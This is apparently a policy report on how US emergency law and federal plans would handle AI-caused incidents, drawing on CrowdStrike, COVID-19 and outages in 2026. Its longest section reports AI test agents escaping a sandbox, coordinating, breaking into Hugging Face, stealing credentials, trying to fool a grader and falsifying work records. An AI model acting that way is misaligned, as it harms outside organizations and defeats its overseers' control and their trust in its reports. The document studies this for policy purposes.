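The outage is some evidence that companies can deal with a large software failure without a federal commander. But recovery depended on CrowdStrike, which quickly identified the faulty file and could tell everyone to delete it, and the file had affected every machine in much the same way. If an AI agent with similar access had instead changed different settings on each computer, depending on what it found there, CrowdStrike could not have published one set of instructions, and a technician could not have been sure that a computer that started properly was safe to use.

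### Plans for power and other infrastructure

The government's plans for infrastructure failures also rely on companies to make the repairs. Under ESF #12, utilities restore the power, while the Department of Energy gathers outage reports, estimates when power will return and helps utilities get past obstacles, such as rules that delay repair crews. FEMA's *Emergency Support Function Annexes* explain that agencies can use the ESFs with or without a Stafford Act declaration.

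The 2017 Power Outage Incident Annex also covers long blackouts. It addresses the failures that follow one another when power is lost, such as water pumps stopping, phone networks draining their batteries and hospitals running out of generator fuel. Responders can use it whether the cause was ice, an attacker or software, but the money available for recovery depends on the cause.

ESF #14 covers problems that spread from one industry to another. For example, a hospital's generator may work while its fuel supplier cannot take payments or dispatch trucks. ESF #14 also covers businesses that no other ESF does.

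Each infrastructure sector now has a permanent federal agency responsible for it, called a sector risk management agency. The Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for water, for example, and the Department of Health and Human Services for health care. Koskinen's council had to assemble a similar arrangement for the year 2000 problem, but today's officials already have one. An agency that knows the companies in its sector can quickly find the right engineer to call, even before it knows what caused a failure.

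All of this works well when the damage doesn't change during repairs. After an ice storm, a power line usually stays fixed once a crew repairs it, so the Department of Energy can estimate when each area will have power again, and FEMA can decide where to send generators.

Suppose that an AI system has blacked out a region by misjudging demand, and that the utility reconnects its customers with the system still in charge. The system could repeat the error that evening, or make a new one because a half-restored grid may be unlike anything in its training data. Estimates of when the power would return would be unreliable until the utility had taken the system out of service. The utility could do that on its own authority if it knew that the system had caused the blackout and still had staff who could run the grid without it. The infrastructure plans offer much less help if the operator cannot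 tell which system is at fault, or if an AI agent is undoing the repairs.

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Secretary of Energy can order power plants to run and utilities to connect with one another during an emergency, and the law's list of causes is open-ended. The Secretary has a stronger power to order emergency measures if the President declares a "grid security emergency", but Congress limited that term to deliberate attacks and geomagnetic storms, so a blackout that an AI system caused by accident would not qualify.

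### The outages of November 2026

In a real emergency, officials may not know for days whether AI is involved. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, separate outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The FAA's network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions (*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026).

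The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals or other bad actors had caused them. The companies also reported no evidence of an attack or a common cause. Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade and said that its outage did not stem from AI. These explanations are plausible, and they differ enough to suggest that the outages had separate causes and happened in the same week by coincidence.

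People understandably suspected otherwise. Microsoft's outage visibly disrupted its AI assistant, Copilot, along with email, although AI was not the cause. A cyberattack also hit an unclassified CIA system that month, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues added the attack to a later version of their article. An official following the news would have seen accidents and an attack together, with no obvious way to tell them apart.

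AI did have an indirect part in at least one outage. AI tools are finding security flaws faster than before, and organizations are hurrying to patch them before attackers can use them, but hasty patches can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects many more such outages in the coming months. If so, clusters of unrelated failures will become more common, and each cluster will look a little like a coordinated attack.

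Whether the NSA's outage was an "AI incident" depends on how far back one traces its causes. An AI tool apparently helped to find flaws, people decided to patch them quickly, and a patch caused problems. NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident includes harm from an AI system's "use", which could just about cover this. But no AI system was misbehaving, and switching one off would not have restored anything. A plan that took effect whenever AI was one of the causes would soon be in effect all the time.

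Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, found the absence of an attacker the frightening part. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reported that some people were frightened enough to start panic buying. Representative Jim Turner had worried about panic buying in 1999, saying that officials would cause a gas shortage on December 31 if they told everyone to fill their tanks that day. Suiter later credited Koskinen, who spoke for the government throughout, with helping to prevent an overreaction. Koskinen had almost two years to explain a fault that engineers understood, whereas a spokesperson in November 2026 had to reassure people within hours, before anyone could be sure what had failed.

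Emergency managers did not need to know what had caused the outages before helping stranded travelers or people who could not reach their money. Anyone considering shutting down an AI model that week would have needed to know much more. The evidence was spread across the records of separate companies and agencies, each of which could see only its own failure. If one faulty model had caused all five outages, the first reports might have looked much the same.

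## COVID-19: a nationwide emergency under public-health and disaster law

COVID-19 reached every state within weeks and kept causing new harm for more than three years. That makes it the closest precedent for an AI system that fails everywhere and keeps failing. Federal officials had health law, disaster law and several pandemic plans. They found money and legal authority quickly, but had much more trouble deciding who was in charge and distributing supplies that every state wanted.

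### The declarations of early 2020

On January 31, 2020, ten days after the first confirmed US case, Health and Human Services Secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. The Secretary can do this after consulting health officials, without a governor's request or a damage assessment. The declaration lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, and Azar and his successors kept renewing it until May 2023.

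Section 319 lets the Secretary waive various federal health rules, according to *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lee, Lister and colleagues, 2021). Some further waivers for hospitals that treat Medicare and Medicaid patients normally also require a presidential declaration, which President Donald Trump made on March 13 under a separate law, the National Emergencies Act. If an AI system corrupted hospital records across a state, the same two declarations might let hospitals fall behind on paperwork without losing federal payments, provided the Secretary accepted that the failure was a public health emergency.

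On the same day, Trump declared a nationwide emergency under section 501(b) of the Stafford Act, which no President had done before. At first the declaration authorized only one kind of FEMA aid, which reimbursed governments and some nonprofits for 75 percent of their spending to protect the public. Trump also invited governors to request major disaster declarations. New York received the first on March 20, and within weeks every state, the District of Columbia, five territories and the Seminole Tribe of Florida had one. President Joe Biden later approved declarations for two more tribes, bringing the total to 59. These were the first major disaster declarations for an infectious disease, and the first time that every state had one for the same incident.

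The Small Business Administration began issuing its own disaster declarations on March 16, which let businesses borrow to cover lost income even if they had no physical damage. Earlier that month, Congress had specified that the coronavirus counted as a disaster for this purpose.

### How a virus became a natural catastrophe

The Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster covers any "natural catastrophe" and lists examples, none of which is a disease. In *Would an Influenza Pandemic Qualify as a Major Disaster*, Liu (2008), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, noted that a Senate bill would have made outbreaks of infectious disease explicitly eligible, but that Congress had not enacted it. One could infer that Congress meant to leave disease out, or only that the bill's sponsors wanted to remove doubt about whether the Act already covered it.

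The case for counting a virus as a major disaster depends heavily on the word "including" before the statute's list of examples, which usually means that a list is incomplete. Legal Planet's *Is a Pandemic a Major Disaster?* (2020) made this point the day before New York's declaration and also cited dictionary definitions of "catastrophe". The first, a momentous tragic event, fits the coronavirus well, but another, a violent and sudden change in a feature of the earth, does not. The statute's examples favor the narrower meaning, since nearly all of them are sudden events involving weather, water or the ground. But the list also includes drought, which develops slowly over a wide area, much as an epidemic does.

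The broad reading seems reasonable, and it met little opposition because few people have grounds to sue when the government offers money to every state. But it does not bind later Presidents. Lee, Horn and colleagues (2022) point out in *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* that a future administration could read the list more strictly and refuse requests during the next pandemic.

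An AI failure would not count as natural under any interpretation, so a state would probably receive only emergency aid. In Flint, that aid included drinking water, filters and testing kits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance for Public Health Incidents*.

### Paying for a disaster without wreckage

FEMA's programs are designed for disasters that have a location, a beginning and an end, and that cause physical damage. The pandemic had no clear boundaries and damaged no buildings. FEMA normally requires the emergency protective work it funds to be finished within six months, but it kept extending its pandemic aid. It paid for tests, vaccination sites, hotel rooms for homeless people in California, and restaurant meals for people in need.

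In August 2020, Trump authorized FEMA to spend up to $44 billion to help replace lost wages. FEMA's usual unemployment aid is only for people who cannot get regular unemployment insurance. The administration wanted to supplement regular benefits, so it relied on a general power to meet households' "other needs", which FEMA normally uses to replace belongings or pay for funerals. FEMA began accepting applications from states within 48 hours.

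The lost wages program is a useful precedent for AI incidents because it replaced income for people whose property was undamaged. Household grants are also available under an emergency declaration, so a President could arguably repeat the program after an AI failure closed workplaces for weeks. States would have to provide a quarter of the money, as they did in 2020. FEMA still could not pay the rent or mortgage of someone who had lost income but not their home. It once had that power, but Congress removed it in a 2000 law, partly to control costs.

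By March 2024, FEMA had spent $103.6 billion on COVID-19 and committed $125.3 billion, according to GAO's *Disaster Relief Fund* (2024). The amount spent is about a thousand times the entire Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. CIDRAP's *GAO report critical of FEMA's handling of pandemic* reported that Congress had appropriated $97 billion. FEMA expected the total to reach $171.6 billion by August 2026, according to RealClearWire's *Waste of the Day* (2024), a column critical of the spending. FEMA underestimated its pandemic costs in both 2021 and 2022. In August 2023, its disaster fund ran so low that the agency paused spending that was not essential to saving or sustaining lives.

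The federal government is still paying for the COVID-19 response. FEMA (2026) announced another $657 million in April for governments and health care facilities, and said that roughly $8 billion had been recovered through reviews for costs that patient revenue had already covered.

FEMA kept its national coordination center at the highest level of activation for 426 days, longer than ever before. In July 2020 it had 2,245 of its 20,831 employees working on the pandemic while it managed 114 active disasters. It had begun handing some pandemic work back to other agencies in June, partly to prepare for hurricanes and wildfires.

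### From the health department to FEMA

Planners had expected the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to lead. By law, its Secretary leads the federal public health and medical response to an emergency, and HHS coordinates Emergency Support Function #8. The Biological Incident Annex of January 2017 assumed that HHS would be the lead federal agency if there was no Stafford Act declaration. FEMA's 2018 pandemic plan also gave HHS the lead, as did the version that staff from the two agencies adapted for COVID-19 and finished on March 13.

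HHS could still lead after a presidential emergency declaration. When the President declared emergencies in New York and New Jersey over West Nile virus, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, led the response. The Congressional Research Service (2020) explained on March 13 that the Stafford Act did not displace the health secretary's own powers.

In practice the leadership changed repeatedly, as the chronology compiled by Lee and colleagues shows:

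| Date | Who led |
|---|---|
| January 29, 2020 | Azar, as chair of a new White House task force |
| February 26 | Vice President Mike Pence, with Azar still chairing the task force |
| March 13 | HHS overall, with FEMA directing Stafford Act aid |
| March 19 | FEMA overall, with HHS directing the public health response |
| March 20 | FEMA, through a decision-making group of four FEMA and HHS officials |
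| June 15 | FEMA still in a leading role, with HHS again overseeing the working groups |
| January 20, 2021 | A new White House team under Jeffrey Zients |

FEMA had little time to prepare. In early March it said it was not planning for a Stafford Act declaration, and it did not yet have a seat on the White House task force. It declined a House subcommittee's invitation to testify, explaining that it had little to say. Trump and Pence put FEMA in charge on March 18.

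*Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021), FEMA's review of its own performance, draws on hundreds of interviews and more than 7,000 survey responses. Senior officials told the reviewers that the lines of authority had been clear, but people working under them disagreed. Some had never heard about the change of lead agency and were still following the announcement of March 13. HHS had moved eight task forces into FEMA's coordination center, where several duplicated the work of existing teams. Most had a leader from each agency, and staff could not tell whether the two were equals and sometimes received conflicting orders. It took two or three weeks to define the task forces' roles. FEMA and HHS also kept their information in separate systems.

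GAO heard similar complaints from outside the federal government. One local health official called the early federal response "incoherent, confusing, and uncoordinated". Officials had known about this weakness for a decade without fixing it. GAO had warned about unclear roles in a pandemic as early as 2009, and HHS found much the same problem in Crimson Contagion, a 2019 flu pandemic exercise.

It is hard to say how much damage the confusion did, because masks would have been scarce under any leader and FEMA's review did not assess HHS or the White House. Mark Ghilarducci, then California's emergency services director, thought FEMA had done its best after taking over so late.

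People in the field also disagreed about who should have led. The International Association of Emergency Managers wanted FEMA to coordinate every kind of incident. Former FEMA administrator Craig Fugate thought putting FEMA in the lead had wasted much of the CDC's expertise, because FEMA is "the ultimate support agency". *Disease Outbreak and National Security* (2022) proposes a new statute that would treat outbreaks as threats to national security.

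Fugate's argument applies even more strongly to AI, about which FEMA knows less than it knows about disease. But HHS lost the lead on COVID-19 despite its expertise. HHS and the CDC had managed the H1N1 flu, Ebola and Zika, but COVID-19 also required buying and moving vast quantities of supplies. Similarly, a technical agency might lead the response to an AI incident while engineers look for the fault, and FEMA might have to take over once hospitals and households in every state need help.

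An AI annex should therefore name the first lead agency and explain how the lead passes from one agency to another. FEMA's reviewers found that Presidential Policy Directive 44, which governs the choice of lead agency before a declaration, does not specify what happens to that agency afterward. This gap would affect an AI incident that began without a declaration and later received one. The President could still ignore the annex, but staff would at least have instructions for a change of lead.

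### Mutual aid when every state needs help

In the spring of 2020, nearly every state wanted the same masks, ventilators and nurses. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, compared buying ventilators to bidding against the other states on eBay.

The FEMA and HHS officials responsible for allocating supplies had to ration them. They compared states' cases, deaths and free intensive care beds, and told states to use up their own supplies before asking for more. Some governors who thought they were getting too little went around FEMA's regional offices and appealed to the White House. Medical staff were also scarce, and in August 2021 FEMA told states that needed more to try other measures first, such as calling back retirees.

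Mutual aid continued because the virus peaked at different times in different places. Oregon sent New York 140 ventilators in April 2020, when New York's outbreak was far worse than Oregon's. That summer, cases rose in the central states while they leveled off or fell on the coasts. A faulty AI model used nationwide might affect every region at once, leaving none free to help the others.

A state that finds a software repair can share it without giving anything up, whereas Oregon had 140 fewer ventilators after sharing them. But if technicians have to visit each hospital, as they had to visit many computers after the CrowdStrike outage, states would compete for their time. Someone would then have to decide which hospitals to help first, and could reasonably start with the rationing rules of 2020.

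FEMA could also increase the supply of medical goods. It arranged 249 cargo flights that cut delivery times from more than a month by sea to about five days. Under the Defense Production Act, it put federal orders ahead of other customers', restricted exports and seized hoarded equipment. FEMA used these powers over private companies to obtain and distribute scarce goods, which is a different problem from stopping a company from running a harmful product.

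### What health officials had that AI responders lack

Delivering supplies did not stop the virus. For that, officials relied on public health institutions and laws that have no close equivalent for AI.

State laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to health departments, which share the information with the CDC. This surveillance was limited for COVID-19 because a faulty CDC test kit delayed widespread testing in February 2020 and, as the CDC later estimated, about half of transmission happened before people had symptoms. Still, officials had a common way to count cases and see where they were rising. No national agency would routinely receive comparable reports if an AI model began altering medication doses in hospitals.

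The CDC also had standing teams of specialists who had studied coronaviruses before the pandemic, and HHS managed a national stockpile of medical supplies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has AI experts, but far less experience than the CDC in sending investigators into the field.

Health officials could also act against the source of the harm. On January 17, 2020, before the first confirmed US case, the CDC and customs officers began screening travelers from Wuhan at three airports. Two weeks later, the CDC quarantined 195 Americans who had returned from Wuhan, the first federal quarantine in more than 50 years. States had broader powers, and by mid-April most Americans were under stay-at-home orders. A governor could perhaps use similar emergency powers to make hospitals and utilities stop using a faulty AI model, but would have much less control over a developer running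 it from another state.

Courts set limits on these powers. In September 2020 the CDC halted many evictions nationwide, reasoning that people who lost their homes would crowd in with others and spread the virus. It relied on a public health law that gives examples of permissible measures, such as fumigation and pest extermination. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended the moratorium, partly because it thought those examples pointed to a narrower power. States had little reason to challenge the President's broad reading of the Stafford Act, but landlords had a strong reason to sue over the CDC's reading of the public health law. A developer ordered to shut down a profitable model would also have a strong reason to sue.

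## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers store and share AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do it. This is the clearest real case so far of AI agents attacking an outside organization on their own. The damage was small, and the two companies cooperated willingly once they understood what had happened. However, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, nine days after it began.

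### From the test to the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop them from helping with hacking. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. The ones that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release.

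OpenAI had several warnings. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software repository in the spring. On May 26 some agents reached the internet, and an internal team noticed. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the repository and it went down. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that the agents were communicating.

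Agents were back on the internet early on July 8, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. (Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.)

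On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers the next day, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By July 13 they had copied four private code repositories and collected many of the company's internal passwords and keys. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets.

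### What the agents wanted

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a practice target through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the automated grader would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So they tried to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this effort was the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face.

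OpenAI (2026) said publicly on July 21 that the models were after the test's solutions, and its August technical report still described the break-in that way. The METR account is more convincing because the agents already had the flags, although METR's investigators had to use AI tools to read so many long transcripts and said these tools were often unreliable. As far as they could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were worried about, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the sandbox.

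This kind of motive makes it hard to predict where such agents will go next. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a criminal could sell.

### Who noticed and who stopped it

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through monitoring software that uses AI to sort real threats from routine noise. The exact date is uncertain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week", but the Journal reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday, July 11. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced its credentials.

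Hugging Face's responders asked commercial AI models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions. A federal response team would need to arrange that kind of access before an emergency.

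Hugging Face could expel the agents from its own systems but could not shut them down. Many of the agents' runs had ended on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, so Hugging Face's response may not fully explain why the attack ended. OpenAI kept running the test. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found access keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to take control of part of OpenAI's research network.

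Those actions set off an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day.

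The first shutdowns came about eleven days after the agents got back onto the internet. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 it found another version still running. Some of this effort was a precaution after the immediate danger had passed. Still, even a willing developer that controls its own computers may need days to be sure that it has stopped every copy of a model. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests across the company, and it says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

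### What the government did

The FBI is the first agency known to have heard about the break-in. Hugging Face said on July 16 that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites a source who said the company called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

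On July 23 a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The public record does not show who briefed Kratsios or when.

It also does not show that OpenAI itself told the FBI, CISA or any other agency before its public announcement. The technical report describes help from outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and the maker of the repository software, but mentions no government agency. On August 10, Representative Casar's office (2026) published a letter in which 29 members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or other agencies, and whether it had told CISA about the software flaws its models discovered. OpenAI replied on August 31, and Casar (2026)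 complained two days later that the reply named no agency.

No public record has emerged of a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, an activated Emergency Support Function, a designated lead federal agency or an official severity rating. This is weak evidence that none existed, because agencies can coordinate without announcing it. But after the SolarWinds intrusion, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced their coordination in a joint statement within days, as Defense Daily's *FBI, CISA, ODNI Coordinating Whole-Of-Government Response To Cyber Hack* reported, so most likely they did not form a group this time.

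A coordinating agency could have helped between July 16 and July 20. Hugging Face had records of the intruder and had gone to the FBI, while OpenAI had records of agents escaping from the same test in June and early July. Neither company knew what the other had. An agency could have asked the few developers with models capable of such an attack whether they had seen anything similar. This might have identified the source sooner, but only if OpenAI's security staff had recognized the pattern and answered candidly.

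Congress responded more visibly than the executive branch. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a July 31 letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate's disaster management subcommittee, opened an investigation, CyberScoop reported. He gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) questioned in a letter whether OpenAI had limited the METR inquiry by controlling its terms. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity. They acknowledge that OpenAI set the dates and could redact their report, but say they noted anything important it removed.

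### Which triggers the break-in met

Most of the routes to federal help were closed, mainly because the break-in did so little harm outside the two companies.

| Trigger | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Major disaster declaration | No | There was no natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion |
| Emergency declaration | Almost certainly not | No state needed federal help to protect lives, property or public health |
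| Directive 5 coordination by Homeland Security | Probably not | No public sign that several agencies were substantially involved |
| Cyber incident under Directive 41 | Yes | Agents entered and took data from another company's computers |
| Significant cyber incident | Arguable | The harm was small, but the danger was unclear at the time |
| Cyber Response and Recovery Fund | No | No record of the required declaration |

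With hindsight, the break-in looks like level 2 on the six-level severity scale, below the usual threshold for a significant incident. The agents took some data and credentials from one company and misused a few accounts elsewhere. But an official reading Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 would have known only that an unidentified AI system had taken over much of a well-defended company's infrastructure in a weekend, and that nobody knew who was running it or whether it had finished. Level 3 would have been a reasonable rating that day, because Directive 41 doesn't require officials to wait for the harm to occur.

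Each company led its own response and, as far as the public record shows, paid for it. It is not known whether OpenAI compensated Hugging Face.

### If the target had been a hospital or a grid operator

The agents chose Hugging Face because they guessed that it held material related to their test. Suppose they had guessed the same about a hospital network, perhaps one that hosts a university's research data, and nothing at OpenAI had gone differently.

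Hugging Face could take servers offline and rebuild them without endangering anyone. If intruders controlled a hospital's network, the hospital might have to disconnect patient records, laboratory systems and the pharmacy while its beds were full, and it would probably send ambulances elsewhere. The agents could cause such disruption without intending to. In early July, they had caused an outage of OpenAI's own software repository by using it so heavily.

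The incident would then almost certainly count as significant under Directive 41. The FBI, CISA and the Department of Health and Human Services would all be substantially involved, which is enough for Homeland Security to coordinate under Directive 5. Federal medical teams could deploy under ESF #8. If several emergency rooms closed, a governor could plausibly ask for an emergency declaration, but not for a major disaster declaration.

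Reporting would not necessarily be quick. Under federal health privacy rules, a hospital must tell the health department about a large breach of patient data within 60 days. But under mandatory reliability standards, an electric grid operator must notify CISA and the industry's information-sharing center within an hour of determining that a cyber incident has compromised important control systems.

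If the agents caused a blackout, the Department of Energy would work to restore power under ESF #12, and President Bush's 2003 declaration for New York would be a precedent for emergency aid. The Secretary of Energy's strongest powers would depend on whether the intrusion was malicious. On July 16, the intrusion would have looked like a deliberate attack by someone unknown. By July 21, the government would have known that the attackers were OpenAI's test agents, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Identifying the source would tell officials whom to contact, but it could also weaken the case for using an emergency power. Lawyers could argue that agents act maliciously if they recognize that an attack is outside their task, but nobody has tested that argument.

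For both targets, OpenAI would still be the only organization able to stop the agents, and it would still not know they were responsible. Finding out might take longer, because few hospitals have a security team that can analyze an AI-driven attack in hours. Government offices could be exposed too. Former officials and security experts quoted in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) think aging systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could give agents similar ways in.

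The hospital or utility would have to pay for its own recovery and then seek the money from OpenAI. It might get a grant from the cyber response fund if the Secretary of Homeland Security made the necessary declaration.

### Who has to report an AI incident

Congress has not passed a law that defines an AI incident or sets out when a developer must report one and who should investigate. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. The White House kept the framework secret, showing it to companies in early August but not letting them scan or photograph it. In September, Axios reported that the framework contained no process for companies to publicly report harm that models cause before they are released, the kind of harm Hugging Face suffered.

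Senators had already complained about secrecy. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that the government's AI testing center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. In August, Senator Warner and colleagues asked how the administration was carrying out the June order (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

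The framework could still provide for private reports, and an immediate phone call would help emergency managers more than a public notice. But under a voluntary system, companies decide whether to make that call. After the Hugging Face break-in, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also targeted a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after the story appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

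Incident reporting has been mandatory in California since January 2026, under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

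The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
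- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

Axios reported that state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. That is right for the first three categories, since nobody was hurt, but the fourth may apply. Agents researched how to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and that it found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Reports filed in California are confidential, so the public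 record does not show whether OpenAI filed one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply in July. Its amended definition of an incident closely follows California's. Developers will have 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred to report it to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. New York will therefore receive reports sooner than California, but California's go to the people who run the state's disaster response, who could act on them immediately.

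OpenAI's announcement would have met either deadline, since it came about a day after the company linked the break-in to its agents. The warnings that might have prevented the break-in came on May 26, June 27 and July 5, and neither state's law clearly required OpenAI to report them. Requiring developers to report any unauthorized escape from a test environment would probably help more than shortening the deadline.

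The drawback is that there could be a great many reports. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at major AI companies. It proposes that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A reporting law could similarly require a routine log for most escapes and an immediate call when agents reach someone else's computers.

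### The task force and the lawsuit

According to the Washington Examiner, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton's office already leads intelligence support under Directive 41, so it might have helped between July 16 and July 20, while the attacker was unknown. The task force could also give victims and developers a single place to call, but it is unclear whether it would direct incident response or only advise.

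Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed letting federal officials order the shutdown of dangerous models, according to Lieu's office. This power would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI was willing to stop its agents as soon as it knew what they were doing.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The alerts in June and July support the state's argument. OpenAI has attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and it can point out that it repaired the flaw it found on July 5 before the agents discovered another. The lawsuit could clarify what developers owe the public. It might also bring out the logs that members of Congress requested but did not get, though long after responders could have used them.

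A lawsuit may also make other companies more guarded. Much of the public evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI's August technical report. Wijk and colleagues worried while writing their own report that it might discourage developers from inviting in outside investigators, and a lawsuit would discourage them much more. A law requiring disclosure would make it depend less on a company's goodwill, and legislators could limit how far courts may use a prompt report against the company that filed it.

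## Exercises on AI systems that escape human control

OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face once it knew they were its own, because the models behind them ran on its computers. Agents that had copied themselves onto thousands of other people's computers would be much harder to stop, since no single company could switch them off. The United States has never faced such an emergency, so the best evidence about how officials would handle one comes from exercises.

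### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted about two hours, according to Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet secretaries and other senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

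Fifty people took part, with 11 to 14 in each run. Seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts. RAND invited serving officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. That list does not include FEMA, CISA or the health and energy departments, which would do much of the domestic response work, although some of the former officials may have worked at these agencies.

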